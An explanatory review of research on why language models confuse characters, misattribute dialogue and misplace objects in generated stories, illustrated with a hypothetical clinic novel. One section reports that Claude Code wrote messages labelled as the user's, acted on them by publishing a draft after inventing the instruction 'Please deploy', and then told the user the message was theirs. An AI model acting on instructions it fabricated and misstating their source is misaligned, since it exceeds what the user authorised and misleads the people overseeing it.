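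Gur-Arieh and colleagues then fitted a formula for how strongly the patched model favours the item in group i:

score(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ is greatest for groups in the middle. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ come from the data, and w₂ and w₃ vary with the group. The positional signal therefore spreads over several groups, while each of the other two adds weight to only one.

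On the music task, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the small Gemma model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. The "95% agreement" in the study's summary refers to this similarity, not to the share of correct answers. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating all the groups as equally likely.

### How two characters could be swapped

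Suppose chapter four of the clinic story introduces twenty patients in a row, each with a different injury, and chapter five returns to the tenth, a fisherman called Tomas. If the bell curve has a width of two groups, the positional signal for the patients introduced just before and after Tomas is 88% as strong as the signal for Tomas. Five places away, it is 4% as strong. If the other two signals are weak, the model may give Tomas the injury of the patient before or after him.

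However, the answers from nearby groups came from patched runs, where the researchers had made the mechanisms disagree. When they made two mechanisms point to the same item, the model consistently chose it. A swap in an ordinary text would therefore happen only if the lexical and reflexive signals also failed. In another test, the researchers removed the item that one of these signals pointed to, and the model relied on the noisy positional signal instead. Something similar might happen if chapter five used a nickname for Tomas that chapter four never mentioned, but this is a guess.

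The clinic story has only four named characters. Earlier studies found that linking names to facts by position works well with two or three groups, so having too many characters would not explain why Idris speaks Bram's line.

### Neighbours or lookalikes?

Which of the three mechanisms has the largest share depends on how a model represents word order. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching test on 22 open models. The positional mechanism had the largest share in all 13 models that add position information in the same way in every layer. In the other nine, mostly newer hybrids that treat position differently from layer to layer, either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share.

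They also compared small models that had the same training but different designs. Each prompt hid four numbers in a long text, each labelled with a key of four words, and asked for one of the numbers. The researchers made the keys more alike by having them share words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 16,000 tokens of text:

| Words shared by all four keys | Position in every layer | Hybrid |
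|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0% | 88.2% |
| 1 | 90.8% | 73.0% |
| 2 | 84.6% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 70.8% | 52.6% |

When the hybrid was wrong, it usually gave the number that belonged to another key. The standard design made fewer mistakes, but they were usually of the same kind. The hybrid was much better at tasks that required several numbers at once and didn't require choosing between competing ones.

A hybrid model writing a story might therefore be more likely to confuse two similar nurses than two patients introduced one after the other. But the models in this comparison had 665 million parameters, far too few to write a good novel.

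### Two characters on one word

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) investigated whether a single token can carry facts about two characters. They created 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters. Each character's four-sentence description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery.

They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a model's internal numbers. At the end of each sentence, they used it to predict the trait of every character described so far. An ordinary probe learns only one way to read a trait, but this one could learn several, which the researchers call slots. For the model Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose from 30% with one slot to 47% with two and 56% with four. Guessing would give about 7%.

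One slot specialised in the current character and another in the previous one. If Bob's description follows Alice's, the numbers at the end of Bob's sentences contain his trait in one form and hers in another. The traits of characters further back were harder to read, except those of the first character in the list.

The next experiments used short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." to test whether the model uses the copy of Alice's information on Bob's tokens. The copy affected the answer to "Who came after Alice?" and helped the model detect neighbouring characters with opposite traits. But changing the copy had almost no effect when the question was whether anyone was tall, or what the tall character was called. For those questions, the model relied on Alice's own tokens instead. A probe can therefore find information at a token even when that information doesn't affect the answer.

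### "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food"

Bogdan and Lindsey also tested sentences in which two facts end on the same word. One prompt reads: "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." Together, the two sentences establish four facts:

| | Food | Drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares | Alice | Bob |
| Consumes | Bob | Alice |

Suppose a story says "Alice prepares food and Bob consumes it" and "Bob prepares drinks and Alice consumes them." Both sentences contain the words Alice, Bob, prepares and consumes. If a model only links all four words to both "food" and "drinks", it can't determine that Bob prepares the drinks. It also has to record which person goes with which verb in each sentence.

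The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Guessing between the two nouns would be right half the time, and Qwen3-32B did barely better. Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.5 also struggled. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, succeeded most consistently. Bogdan and Lindsey do not count even 75% accuracy as success, because a model could reach it by recording one of the two facts about each noun and guessing the other.

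Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the two facts end on different words. This suggests that the difficulty comes from putting two bindings on one token.

The researchers do not know how the successful models do it. A model that reasons before it answers could avoid the problem by splitting the sentence in two. In fiction, "Anna cleaned and Idris bandaged the wound" has the same structure, and a model writing a later chapter might confuse who did what. But most sentences in a novel do not have this structure, so it is probably a minor cause of errors.

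### When the right answer is present but unused

Two other studies looked at mistakes models made without patching. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models lists of eight nouns, each paired with an action word. After 64 random tokens, the model had to recall one of the pairs. When it was wrong, a probe could still find the right word 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight.

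The researchers then shifted the residual stream toward the probe's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. This raised accuracy in all eight models they tried, by an average of 17 percentage points. Pythia-1.4B improved from 32% to 75%, but Qwen2.5-14B, which was already at 89%, improved by less than one point. Some errors therefore happen even though the model has the information it needs. When a model was wrong, though, the probe's answer was usually wrong too.

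The probe did little better than chance when a later instruction replaced one of the pairings. This matters for fiction, where facts often change, such as when a character moves. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes a related problem, in which removing an object from one box also affected a model's predictions about other boxes.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave small models a labelled word to remember, followed by filler text with many decoys and a second labelled word. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B recalled the requested word only 20% of the time. In about two-thirds of its errors, it chose another candidate word. A probe found the right word in 74% of those cases, compared with 2% by chance. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's success rate fell to 39%.

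Repeating the correct pairing every 128 tokens almost eliminated the errors. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers rose from 0 to 399 out of 400. Karim and colleagues designed controls that repeat false or irrelevant information but do not report the results, so the repeated format may have contributed to the improvement.

### How close these tests come to a novel

Both main studies use short, artificial descriptions. The texts in *Mixing Mechanisms* are lists of simple statements, and each character in *Slot Machines* has a separate description. Bogdan and Lindsey report that the neat pattern of slots broke down when each turn of a conversation described several characters. Scenes in novels also often describe several characters together.

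Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested longer texts by inserting up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, for a total of about 10,000 tokens, or roughly three chapters of 2,500 words. As the text grew, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal became less precise. At the longest setting, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the groups, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this could help explain why models often miss facts in the middle of a long input.

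This brings the tests closer to a novel in length but not in content. The filler deliberately contained no people or objects to track, and the published results are for one model with 2 billion parameters. In a separate test, the number of groups affected the mechanisms more than the length of the text did, so three real chapters would probably be harder than the same length of filler. But a novel repeats important facts many times, which should make them easier to retrieve.

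Other studies use more natural passages. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts that were still synthetic but gave several facts about each person, such as where Sean comes from and where he lives now. In two models with eight billion parameters, the internal numbers formed a kind of grid, with people along one axis and types of fact along the other. Moving the numbers along either axis changed the answer to match the new person or type of fact. A model could therefore give Sean someone else's home, or give the place he comes from as his home.

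In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) tested short stories in which up to four objects move between places. Two models from 2024 with about 70 billion parameters were almost always right, even about the most complicated stories. People's accuracy on open questions fell from 87% for the simplest stories to 65% for the hardest ones they read, but they had only 40 seconds to read each story. If binding fails in novels written by current models, a large cast, similar characters or long distances in the text are more likely causes than a scene with a few people.

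### Testing the explanation on generated stories

No published study appears to have traced an error in a long generated story to one of these mechanisms. A first step would be to check whether the wrong detail belongs to someone else in the story, as it should if the model confused two characters. Idris's confession fits this pattern, but the change from Bishop Armitage to Bishop Haldane does not, unless the story already had a Haldane. Li and colleagues recorded where contradictions occurred in their stories, but they do not report how many of the wrong details belonged to another character.

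If an imprecise positional signal causes swaps, the wrong detail should often come from a character introduced just before or after the right one. In a cast of 20, this would happen about 10% of the time by chance. A higher rate would not prove this explanation, because characters introduced together often have similar roles and appear in the same scenes. Researchers could separate these possibilities by changing the order in which the characters first appear while keeping their roles the same.

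A more direct test would require an open model, since researchers need access to its activations. They could collect errors the model made with the correct fact in its context window, go back to the point just before each error, and use a probe to look for the right character. They could then shift the residual stream toward that character and let the model continue. If this corrected many more errors than random shifts of the same size, it would be good evidence that failed binding had caused those errors.

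Ravulapalli and colleagues used the same comparison in their word-pair test, where random shifts corrected between 2% and 18% of errors. Their own method left between 64% and 97% of correct answers unchanged, depending on the model. A story would be harder to test because it has no single correct next word. The model could correctly refer to Idris by name, as "he" or as "the nurse".

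## Dialogue given to the wrong speaker

In chapter three of the clinic story, Idris confesses to selling a boat that was Bram's. The mistake is in the speech tag, the phrase that names the speaker, and replacing "Idris" with "Bram" would repair it. Other mistakes about who speaks need different repairs:

| Mistake | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The tag names the wrong person | "I sold the boat in March," Idris said. | Change the name |
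| Untagged lines get out of step | Josefa and Bram talk without tags, and from some point on each speaks the other's lines. | Add a tag or remove a line |
| Only someone else could say the line | Josefa asks Idris when she can leave, and he answers, "Tomorrow, and your old room at my house is ready." | Rewrite the line |
| A later passage misremembers who spoke | Bram confesses in chapter three, but in chapter four Josefa is angry with Anna for breaking the news. | Correct the later passage |

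The position of the dialogue tag may affect which mistake a model makes, because it writes one token at a time. When the speech comes first, as in "'I sold the boat in March,' Idris said," the model has already written the speech when it chooses a name, so the mistake is in the name. The model may have confused two characters who appear close together in the text. If the tag comes first, the model has to find words that suit the named speaker, and a mistake is more likely to be in the content.

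A writer can also give a character a false memory on purpose. Josefa might blame Anna because she was half asleep when her father spoke, as long as the story gives some sign of this.

### How one extra line reverses a conversation

Novelists often leave out tags when two people talk, and readers assume that the speakers take turns. Suppose Josefa turns to her father after his confession and asks about the boat. The table shows who seems to be speaking in a six-line exchange, and who seems to be speaking if the model adds one more line for Bram as a separate paragraph:

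| Line | Original six lines | With the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| "Who has her now?" | Josefa | Josefa |
| "A couple from the islands." | Bram | Bram |
| "They paid what I asked." | (not included) | Josefa |
| "Do they know about the rudder?" | Josefa | Bram |
| "I told them. They've had it mended." | Bram | Josefa |
| "You might have told me as well." | Josefa | Bram |
| "I got as far as the ward door." | Bram | Josefa |

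The extra line doesn't contradict anything, but every line after it seems to come from the wrong person. A careful reader will notice the problem at "I told them", because Josefa has only just heard about the sale, and will then have to go back to find where the turns went wrong. If the last four lines had been apologies that either of them could have made, perhaps nobody would notice.

A second extra line would put the speakers back in order, because the apparent speaker depends only on whether the number of earlier lines is odd or even. A tag does the same, as does a short action such as "Bram rubbed his eyes" in the same paragraph as his words. When a speech runs over two paragraphs, the convention in English is to omit the closing quotation mark at the end of the first, so one missing or unwanted quotation mark can change the apparent speaker.

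The model has no hidden list of speakers. If it continues with the lines that Josefa and Bram would have spoken anyway, the two speakers are swapped throughout the exchange, as in the table. If it follows the order of turns on the page, only the extra line is wrong. Anna and Idris are also at the bedside, and once either of them speaks, the order of turns is no longer enough to identify the speaker.

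### How programs identify a speaker

Quotation attribution is the task of identifying who speaks each quoted line in a text. Literary scholars use it to study how characters talk and who talks to whom. Researchers divide quotations into three types, according to what the narrator reveals about the speaker:

- An explicit quotation has a tag with a name, such as "said Bram".
- An anaphoric quotation has a tag with a pronoun or a description, such as "she said" or "said the surgeon". Those with a pronoun are also known as pronominal.
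- An implicit quotation has no tag.

*Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Epure and colleagues, 2024) identifies three kinds of quotation in a short excerpt from *Pride and Prejudice*. Mrs. Bennet's remark about Mr. Bingley's arrival is explicitly attributed to her. Mr. Bennet's refusal to visit Bingley has no tag, but the reader can identify him because he is answering his wife and complains that she made him go on such a visit last year. A little later he calls the custom "an etiquette I despise", with the tag "said he", and the reader has to work out who "he" is.

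The same study tested Llama 3, an open language model, on the task. The researchers numbered the quotations in long stretches of each chapter, gave the model a list of the characters and their aliases, and asked it to name the speaker of every quotation. On 22 novels, the small version, with eight billion parameters, was right 91% of the time, compared with 79% for the best earlier program. Because the model might have memorised famous books, the researchers also tested it on a novel published after its training data ended. The small version got 98% right, and the version with 70 billion parameters made three mistakes in 1,442 quotations. That novel was evidently easy, since the earlier program also got 98% or 99% right.

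In *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Attali and Epure (2026) got better results than the small Llama model by using ModernBERT, a much smaller model that analyses text but does not write it. Their system first links each quotation to a nearby mention of a character, such as "Bram", "he" or "her father". It scores each candidate mention and turns the scores into probabilities, as a language model does with possible next tokens at a temperature of 1. A separate program, which has already grouped mentions of the same character, then identifies the character.

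Suppose the candidates for the speaker of the boat confession are "Bram" with a score of 2, "he" (meaning Bram) with a score of 1, and "Idris" with a score of 1. Their probabilities are 58%, 21% and 21%, so the system chooses "Bram". Training raises the combined probability of all mentions of the right speaker, here 79% for Bram, so either "Bram" or "he" would be a correct choice.

Earlier systems of this kind analysed a separate passage for each quotation. The new one analyses a passage of up to 2,000 tokens once and uses the result to score every quotation in it, a method that the researchers call joint scoring. They tested it on 22 English novels with more than 35,000 quotations, always using novels that it had not seen in training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

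| System | All | Explicit | Anaphoric | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, joint scoring | 94.5% | 99.3% | 95.5% | 89.3% |
| ModernBERT, one quotation at a time | 92.6% | 98.9% | 91.6% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.8% | 94.9% | 93.1% | 81.8% |
| BookNLP+, an earlier program | 78.5% | 98.6% | 70.2% | 66.4% |

Attributing a line of dialogue is nearly a solved problem when its tag names the speaker, but even the best system gets about one in nine untagged lines wrong. Pronouns and descriptions also help identify the speaker. With passages of 1,000 tokens, joint scoring was right 93.5% of the time when it could use them along with names, and 85.0% when it could use only names.

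Michel and colleagues suggest why joint scoring works better. Even before training on quotations, ModernBERT represents two mentions of the same character more similarly than mentions of different characters. Training on one quotation at a time weakens this distinction over longer distances, while joint training preserves more of it.

The main test was easier than real use because every system had a correct list of the characters and the results cover only characters mentioned at least ten times. In a test without such a list, on the openings of about 90 books, the new system scored 77.5 and the standard program BookNLP scored 68.1. These scores measure how well a system groups each speaker's lines, so they aren't comparable with the percentages in the table.

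### Reading accuracy is not writing accuracy

None of these results measures how often a model gives its own characters the wrong lines, and the most accurate system cannot write stories. A program that identifies speakers in a published novel only has to work out whom the author chose, while a model writing a story has to choose the speaker itself.

A perfect attribution program would miss the error in Idris's confession too, because the tag names Idris as the speaker. To catch it, a checker would also have to know from chapter two that the boat was Bram's.

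Even for untagged lines, the program's own mistakes would be a problem. The 22 novels have about 1,600 quotations each, so at 94.5% accuracy the program gets nearly 90 wrong per novel. If a generated novel of that size contained a dozen misattributed lines, most of the lines the program flagged would be false alarms.

No published study appears to have counted misattributed lines in generated stories. Li and colleagues' list of 19 error subtypes does not include misattributed dialogue, and Wan and Chen use the same list for newer models.

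The closest measures come from generated conversations. *MPCEval*, a benchmark for conversations among several people, scores how well each speaker's lines fit their role and earlier contributions. According to *MPCEval* (2026), a low score may mean that the system has confused the speakers or that a speaker has gradually drifted out of character. The score therefore can't be used to count misattributed lines.

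*MP-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants in group conversations, describes a simpler check that removes the speakers' names from a generated conversation and asks a model to restore them. A second version replaces the names with numbers and asks which person each number stands for. If the check were used on a story, a wrong answer could mean that the line was given to the wrong character, or that anyone might have said it.

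Hidden labels could allow a direct count of slips in untagged dialogue. The model would write the speaker's name beside every line, a program would remove the names, and readers would then identify the speakers. Any mismatch between the readers' answers and the labels would show that the prose had failed to convey who was speaking. However, writing the labels might help the model keep track of speakers, so the count could be too low for ordinary stories. It would also miss errors in the labels themselves, such as another character's confession that the model had labelled "Idris" from the start.

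### Misremembering who said what

Even if every line in a chapter has the right speaker, a summary of the chapter can change the speakers and cause an error later. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of error in summaries of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, wrote the summaries, and trained annotators checked them. In one illustration, the person says a recipe sounds "very yummy", and a faulty summary attributes the remark to the assistant.

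At most about 24% of the summaries attributed something to the wrong speaker, a figure that also includes summaries that put parts of the conversation in the wrong order. Most types of hallucination in the study appeared in roughly 15 to 30% of summaries. A misattribution usually affected one sentence, most often in the middle of the summary.

That is a high rate for such an easy task. Each conversation had only two speakers, named "Human" and "Assistant", and between 4 and 20 turns. A summariser has more opportunities to confuse speakers in a chapter with four people in a room, although current models are much better than Llama 3.3.

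Ramnath and colleagues then tested whether other models could identify the summaries with misattributions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 73%, GPT-5 71%, Llama 3.1 70B 70% and Qwen2.5 32B 59%. Guessing would give 50%. At most 46 summaries contained the error, so the differences between the first three models could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 was better at noticing that a summary had left out a turn, at 83%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the results suggest that asking a model to check a summary does not reliably catch a change of speaker.

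Models have also confused characters with each other when summarising books. In *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had models write profiles of the main characters of 126 recent novels. One was *Trust*, which contains a second novel, *Bonds*. Benjamin Rask, a character in *Bonds*, is based on Andrew Bevel, a character in the outer story. A model gave Rask some of Bevel's traits, an error the researchers attribute to the book's frequent changes of perspective. A model that confuses two characters in this way could also give one of them the other's words.

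The example is dated, since the strongest models in the study were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers also do not report how often such confusions occurred. They compared ways of summarising on 47 of the shorter novels. GPT-4 Turbo scored 3.83 out of 5 for its account of the characters' relationships when it read the whole book at once, and 3.47 when it updated a summary after each section, much like a rolling summary.

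Systems that store notes can also mix up speakers, especially when two people share a name. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) tested systems that save facts from conversations and add the relevant ones to a model's input. One test combined ten long conversations into a store of 13,435 facts. For questions about a speaker who shared a name with someone else, 54% of the inputs included a fact from another speaker's conversation, though the model might still have ignored it. A story with two Annas could have the same problem if its notes are filed only by first name.

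According to *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026), general-purpose memory systems also tend to lose track of the relationships between people in a group. The paper's system therefore keeps the exact messages, labelled by speaker, alongside the notes derived from them.

In generated stories, the category closest to misattributed dialogue is the "memory contradiction", in which a character's memory conflicts with earlier events. In Wan and Chen's 100,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the judge counted 2.09 of these per 10,000 words with a rolling summary and 1.05 with NSTAgent. This is what we would expect if summaries lose details that structured notes and rereading preserve. But the category covers every kind of false memory, and there is no separate figure for characters who misremember who said something.

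### When a chatbot treats its own words as the user's

A related failure occurs in ordinary chat, where the two speakers are the model and the user. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (January 2026), the programmer Gareth Dwyer described two cases in Anthropic's programming assistant. In one, Dwyer asked for the five worst typos in a draft article. Claude listed them, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the draft. When Dwyer asked what had happened, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In the other, Claude asked whether to continue a search for flights and then answered its own question as if it were the user.

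*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes similar behaviour by Claude as it monitored training runs on its own. Between checks, it wrote messages labelled as coming from a person, then followed the instructions in them. The post and its comments report cases with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In one case, the user pointed out that the message wasn't theirs, and Claude agreed to disregard it.

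One possible cause is the chat software, which adds markers to the model's input to show who wrote each message. If the software attached the user's marker to something Claude had written, Claude would have good reason to treat that text as an instruction. Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, initially preferred this explanation because it would account for Claude's confidence that the user had written the message. The problem had also appeared several times in one day and then not again for months, which would fit a temporary software fault and a change to the model equally well.

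The other possible cause is the model itself, because pretraining teaches it to continue all kinds of text, including both sides of a conversation. Later training and the markers normally stop a chatbot from writing the user's side, but it could still write a message as the user and then respond to it.

A fault in Claude Code alone could not explain several of the reports. In an update to the second article, Dwyer says that readers had seen similar behaviour with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website, often as a conversation approached the limit of the context window. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a May 2026 post on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, describes the same problem with Claude Opus 4.7.

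Research on other models makes the second explanation more plausible. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that models' internal representations of who wrote a text depend heavily on its style, even when the markers indicate a different source. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) looked in 25 models for an internal signal that distinguishes a model's own messages from other people's, and did not find one in 12 of them.

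Training can also make a model speak in the wrong role. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a training method that sometimes caused a model to answer as a character in the user's account instead of as an assistant. A further round of training substantially reduced the problem.

The evidence therefore suggests that the model is at least partly responsible, but all the reports about Claude are anecdotes, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is. Both causes could be involved if the model writes a false message and the software then stores it as the user's. A log of the exact input and output would help show whether Claude wrote the false label in its output or the software added it while processing that output.

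A software fault of this kind could not explain Idris's confession, because an ordinary story has no markers for its characters, only names and dialogue tags. A tendency to identify speakers by style could make fictional characters who talk alike easier to confuse, but no one appears to have tested this in generated stories.

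## Wrong locations and scene references

In the faulty chapter three, Anna looks for the sale papers in a desk at the end of the ward, although Bram locked them in a desk in the boatyard office. Stories can get a location wrong in three ways, and a writer needs different information to avoid each one:

| Mistake | Example | What the writer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A place changes | The boatyard is across the harbour in chapter two and next door to the clinic in chapter five. | A fact that stays the same |
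| A person or object is somewhere it could not be | Bram is at Josefa's bedside, and a moment later he answers the telephone at the boatyard. | The latest location |
| A past event moves | Josefa remembers her father confessing at the boatyard. | The location at the time of the event |

The misplaced desk could be either of the last two mistakes. If the ward has no desk of its own, the passage has moved the office desk there. Otherwise the desk belongs there, and the passage misstates where Bram locked the papers.

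Most features of a place stay the same, so a sentence about the boatyard in chapter one is usually still reliable in chapter ten, but a sentence about where Bram is may be out of date a page later. The writer needs his current location, which depends on everything he has done since that sentence. When a character remembers an earlier scene, the writer needs to know where Bram was then, even if he has since moved.

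Li and colleagues' checker divides wrong locations among several subtypes, including geography, simultaneity and false memories. A room whose description changes could be classed as an appearance error, and a journey that takes too long could be classed as a duration error.

The published rates cover whole categories of error, so they are only upper limits on the rate of location errors the checker found. In stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the checker reported one world-building error (the category that includes geography) per about 230,000 words and one timeline error (the category that includes simultaneity) per about 78,000 words.

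Wrong locations may also be easy to overlook. The checker found 57% of the planted world-building errors, while the two novelists, who worked quickly for little pay, found 9%. One reason could be that the two halves of a geographical contradiction are, on average, separated by 31% of the story's length.

### Following the sale papers

Suppose a corrected version of the clinic story continues with four moves. At the start, the papers are still in the boatyard desk.

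| Event | Where the papers are now | Does the sentence mention them? |
|---|---|---|
| Bram goes back to the boatyard and puts the papers in his coat. | In his coat, at the boatyard | Yes |
| He walks to the clinic. | In his coat, at the clinic | No |
| He gives the papers to Josefa, who puts them in her bedside cabinet. | In the cabinet, in the ward | Yes |
| Idris wheels the cabinet into the storeroom. | In the cabinet, in the storeroom | No |

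If Anna goes to fetch the papers in chapter four, she should go to the storeroom. A model would send her to the ward if it missed the papers' last move, or to the boatyard if it relied on chapter two. A search for "papers" would find the sentences about the coat and the gift but not the two in which the papers move without being mentioned.

Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, gives a rule for this kind of story. An object that someone is holding is wherever that person is, and an object that nobody is holding stays where it was. If O(t) is the object's location after sentence t, H(t) is its holder and P(x, t) is the location of person x, then:

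- O(t) = P(H(t), t) if someone is holding the object
- O(t) = O(t − 1) if nobody is

The rule also works for coats and cabinets if we count them as holders. After the fourth move, the cabinet holds the papers and is in the storeroom. To work out which room the papers are in, a writer has to combine these two facts, which could come from different chapters.

Written notes can omit an object's location. In Wan and Chen's system, a character's entry includes their current location and possessions, and each new version replaces the old one. An object that nobody is carrying has no entry of its own. If a character leaves papers in a cabinet, the papers would be missing from the updated notes unless the model recorded them as part of a past event.

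### Do models keep an updated record?

A model could update its internal record of the papers after each move, or it could work out their location only when it needs to. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, researchers looked for such a record using texts about seven boxes. Each text first lists what the boxes contain and then changes the contents with three operations:

- PUT adds a new object, as in "Put the watch into Box 1."
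- REMOVE takes an object away, as in "Remove the jar from Box 2."
- MOVE transfers an object from one box to another.

The text ends with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "Box 1 contains the". Most of the detailed results are for CodeLlama-13B, a 2023 programming model, and some are for Llama 3.1 70B.

The researchers trained probes on the model's internal activations at the last word before the answer. If the model had kept a complete record, these probes should have identified each object's box. For objects mentioned in the text, they were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% for guessing. Other probes, which predicted only whether an object was in the box named at the end of the text, were right nearly 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

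The researchers also checked whether the model updates a box's contents as it reads each operation. Probes after each operation found only 29% of the objects then in the box, and most of the objects they reported were not there. The model also did not seem to work through the changes in order from layer to layer. The researchers conclude that it gathers the relevant information from the whole text at once, when it reaches the question. In the case of the sale papers, the model would combine all four moves when Anna goes to fetch them.

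Liu's results show why evidence from probes should be treated with caution. In short stories about people carrying objects, a simple probe located the objects correctly 42% of the time. A more elaborate probe, which tracked people and holders separately and then applied the rule, reached 98.1%. But it reached 98.5% when given only the numbers representing each sentence's words before the model had processed them, so the probe was evidently doing the tracking itself.

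A successful probe therefore does not prove that a model keeps a record, and a failed probe may only mean that the model stores the record in a form the probe cannot read.

### A tag that removes too much

The model handles PUT much as it binds a name to a fact. Each layer has several attention heads that work independently. As the model reads the sentence, some heads link the new object to its box. When it reaches the question, other heads find the position of the matching phrase, and a third group copies the object from there.

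For REMOVE, the model marks the object with a "remove tag", which makes the model less likely to name that object in its answer. The tag that affects the answer is attached to the object, regardless of which box the object is in. When the researchers erased the tag from the word for the object, the model named the object again, but erasing the same information from the box's number had no such effect.

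The model treats "the hat is no longer in Box 0" as meaning "the hat is gone". This shortcut gives the right answer in the original test because only one box ever contains a hat. MOVE appears to combine a remove tag on the object with a new link to the box it goes into.

The researchers predicted three situations in which the shortcut would fail, and wrote 300 texts for each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object:

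| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object was never in that box | The hat is in Box 3. Someone removes "the hat" from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain the same kind of object | Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. Someone removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The object comes back | Someone removes the peach from Box 1 and puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

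The example with two pills is the most relevant to fiction. Suppose Anna and Bram each have a key to the boatyard office, and Bram drops his in the harbour. A model with this fault might write that Anna cannot get in because the key is gone.

Erasing the tag repaired many of the failures. It restored the missing object in 66% of CodeLlama's errors when the object had never been in the box, and in 73% when two boxes contained the same kind of object. For Llama, the figures were 59% and 74%. Erasing the tag repaired only 24% of CodeLlama's errors with objects that returned to the box, probably because the model also has to identify which operation came last. It repaired 50% of Llama's errors of that kind, but Llama made only a few.

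The repair is good evidence for the explanation, but it is impractical for writers because it requires access to the model's internal numbers and knowing in advance which tag is causing the error.

With two worked examples in its input, Llama 3.1 70B listed a box's contents correctly 91% of the time after one change to that box, but only 57% of the time after seven.

### How a model follows a swap

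Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied what happens when two boxes exchange their contents. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the question is what R now contains.

A model could rewrite its record straight after the swap. Instead, the four models in the study seem to keep the original links and apply the swap when the question comes. If the original pairs have the numbers 0, 1 and 2, the swap is a function ρ that exchanges the first two:

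ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2

The question is about Box R, which has the number 0. The model changes this number to 1 and retrieves the sock, the object whose original number was 1.

Oh and Demberg traced this process in Gemma 2 9B by copying internal numbers between prompts. Information about the sock went from its first mention to the answer without passing through an updated version of Box R. Information about the swap had its strongest effect at the last token before the answer.

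They also identified a set of 38 of the model's 672 attention heads, which they call a rebinding circuit. With only those heads active, the model answered 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of the same size.

One group of heads points to the right part of the text. When the researchers gave these heads the attention pattern from a prompt that listed the boxes in a different order, the model shifted toward "rabbit", the object in the position the new pattern indicated. The circuits in the other three models reached 71% to 91%, although the Gemma and Llama models carried the numbers in somewhat different ways.

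Oh and Demberg point out that their account agrees with the study of the seven boxes. In both, the model works out the current state when it reaches the question. Some of the work happens earlier. The model adds the remove tag as it reads the operation, and it has some information about a swap before it reaches the question.

However, the two studies agree only on this general strategy. Oh and Demberg did not test PUT or REMOVE, and most of their tests involved a single swap. Neither study shows how a model would follow the sale papers through four moves, two of which are described without mentioning the papers.

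### People and models on short stories

Drożdż and Heilbron report much better results. In their short stories, even a model with 410 million parameters tracked objects about as well as people did, and two models with about 70 billion parameters did far better.

In a typical story, Anna tidies her room. She puts a postcard in a box, moves a scarf from a basket to a drawer, finds a watch there and puts it in the box. The question is where one of the objects is now. The stories have five levels of difficulty, from one object in one place to four objects in four places. The published examples are about 20 to 70 words long.

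The 48 participants read stories from the first four levels. Each answered 18 open questions and 18 multiple-choice questions, with 15 seconds per question. They averaged 75% on the open questions and 79% on the multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell from 89% at the easiest level to 76% at the hardest.

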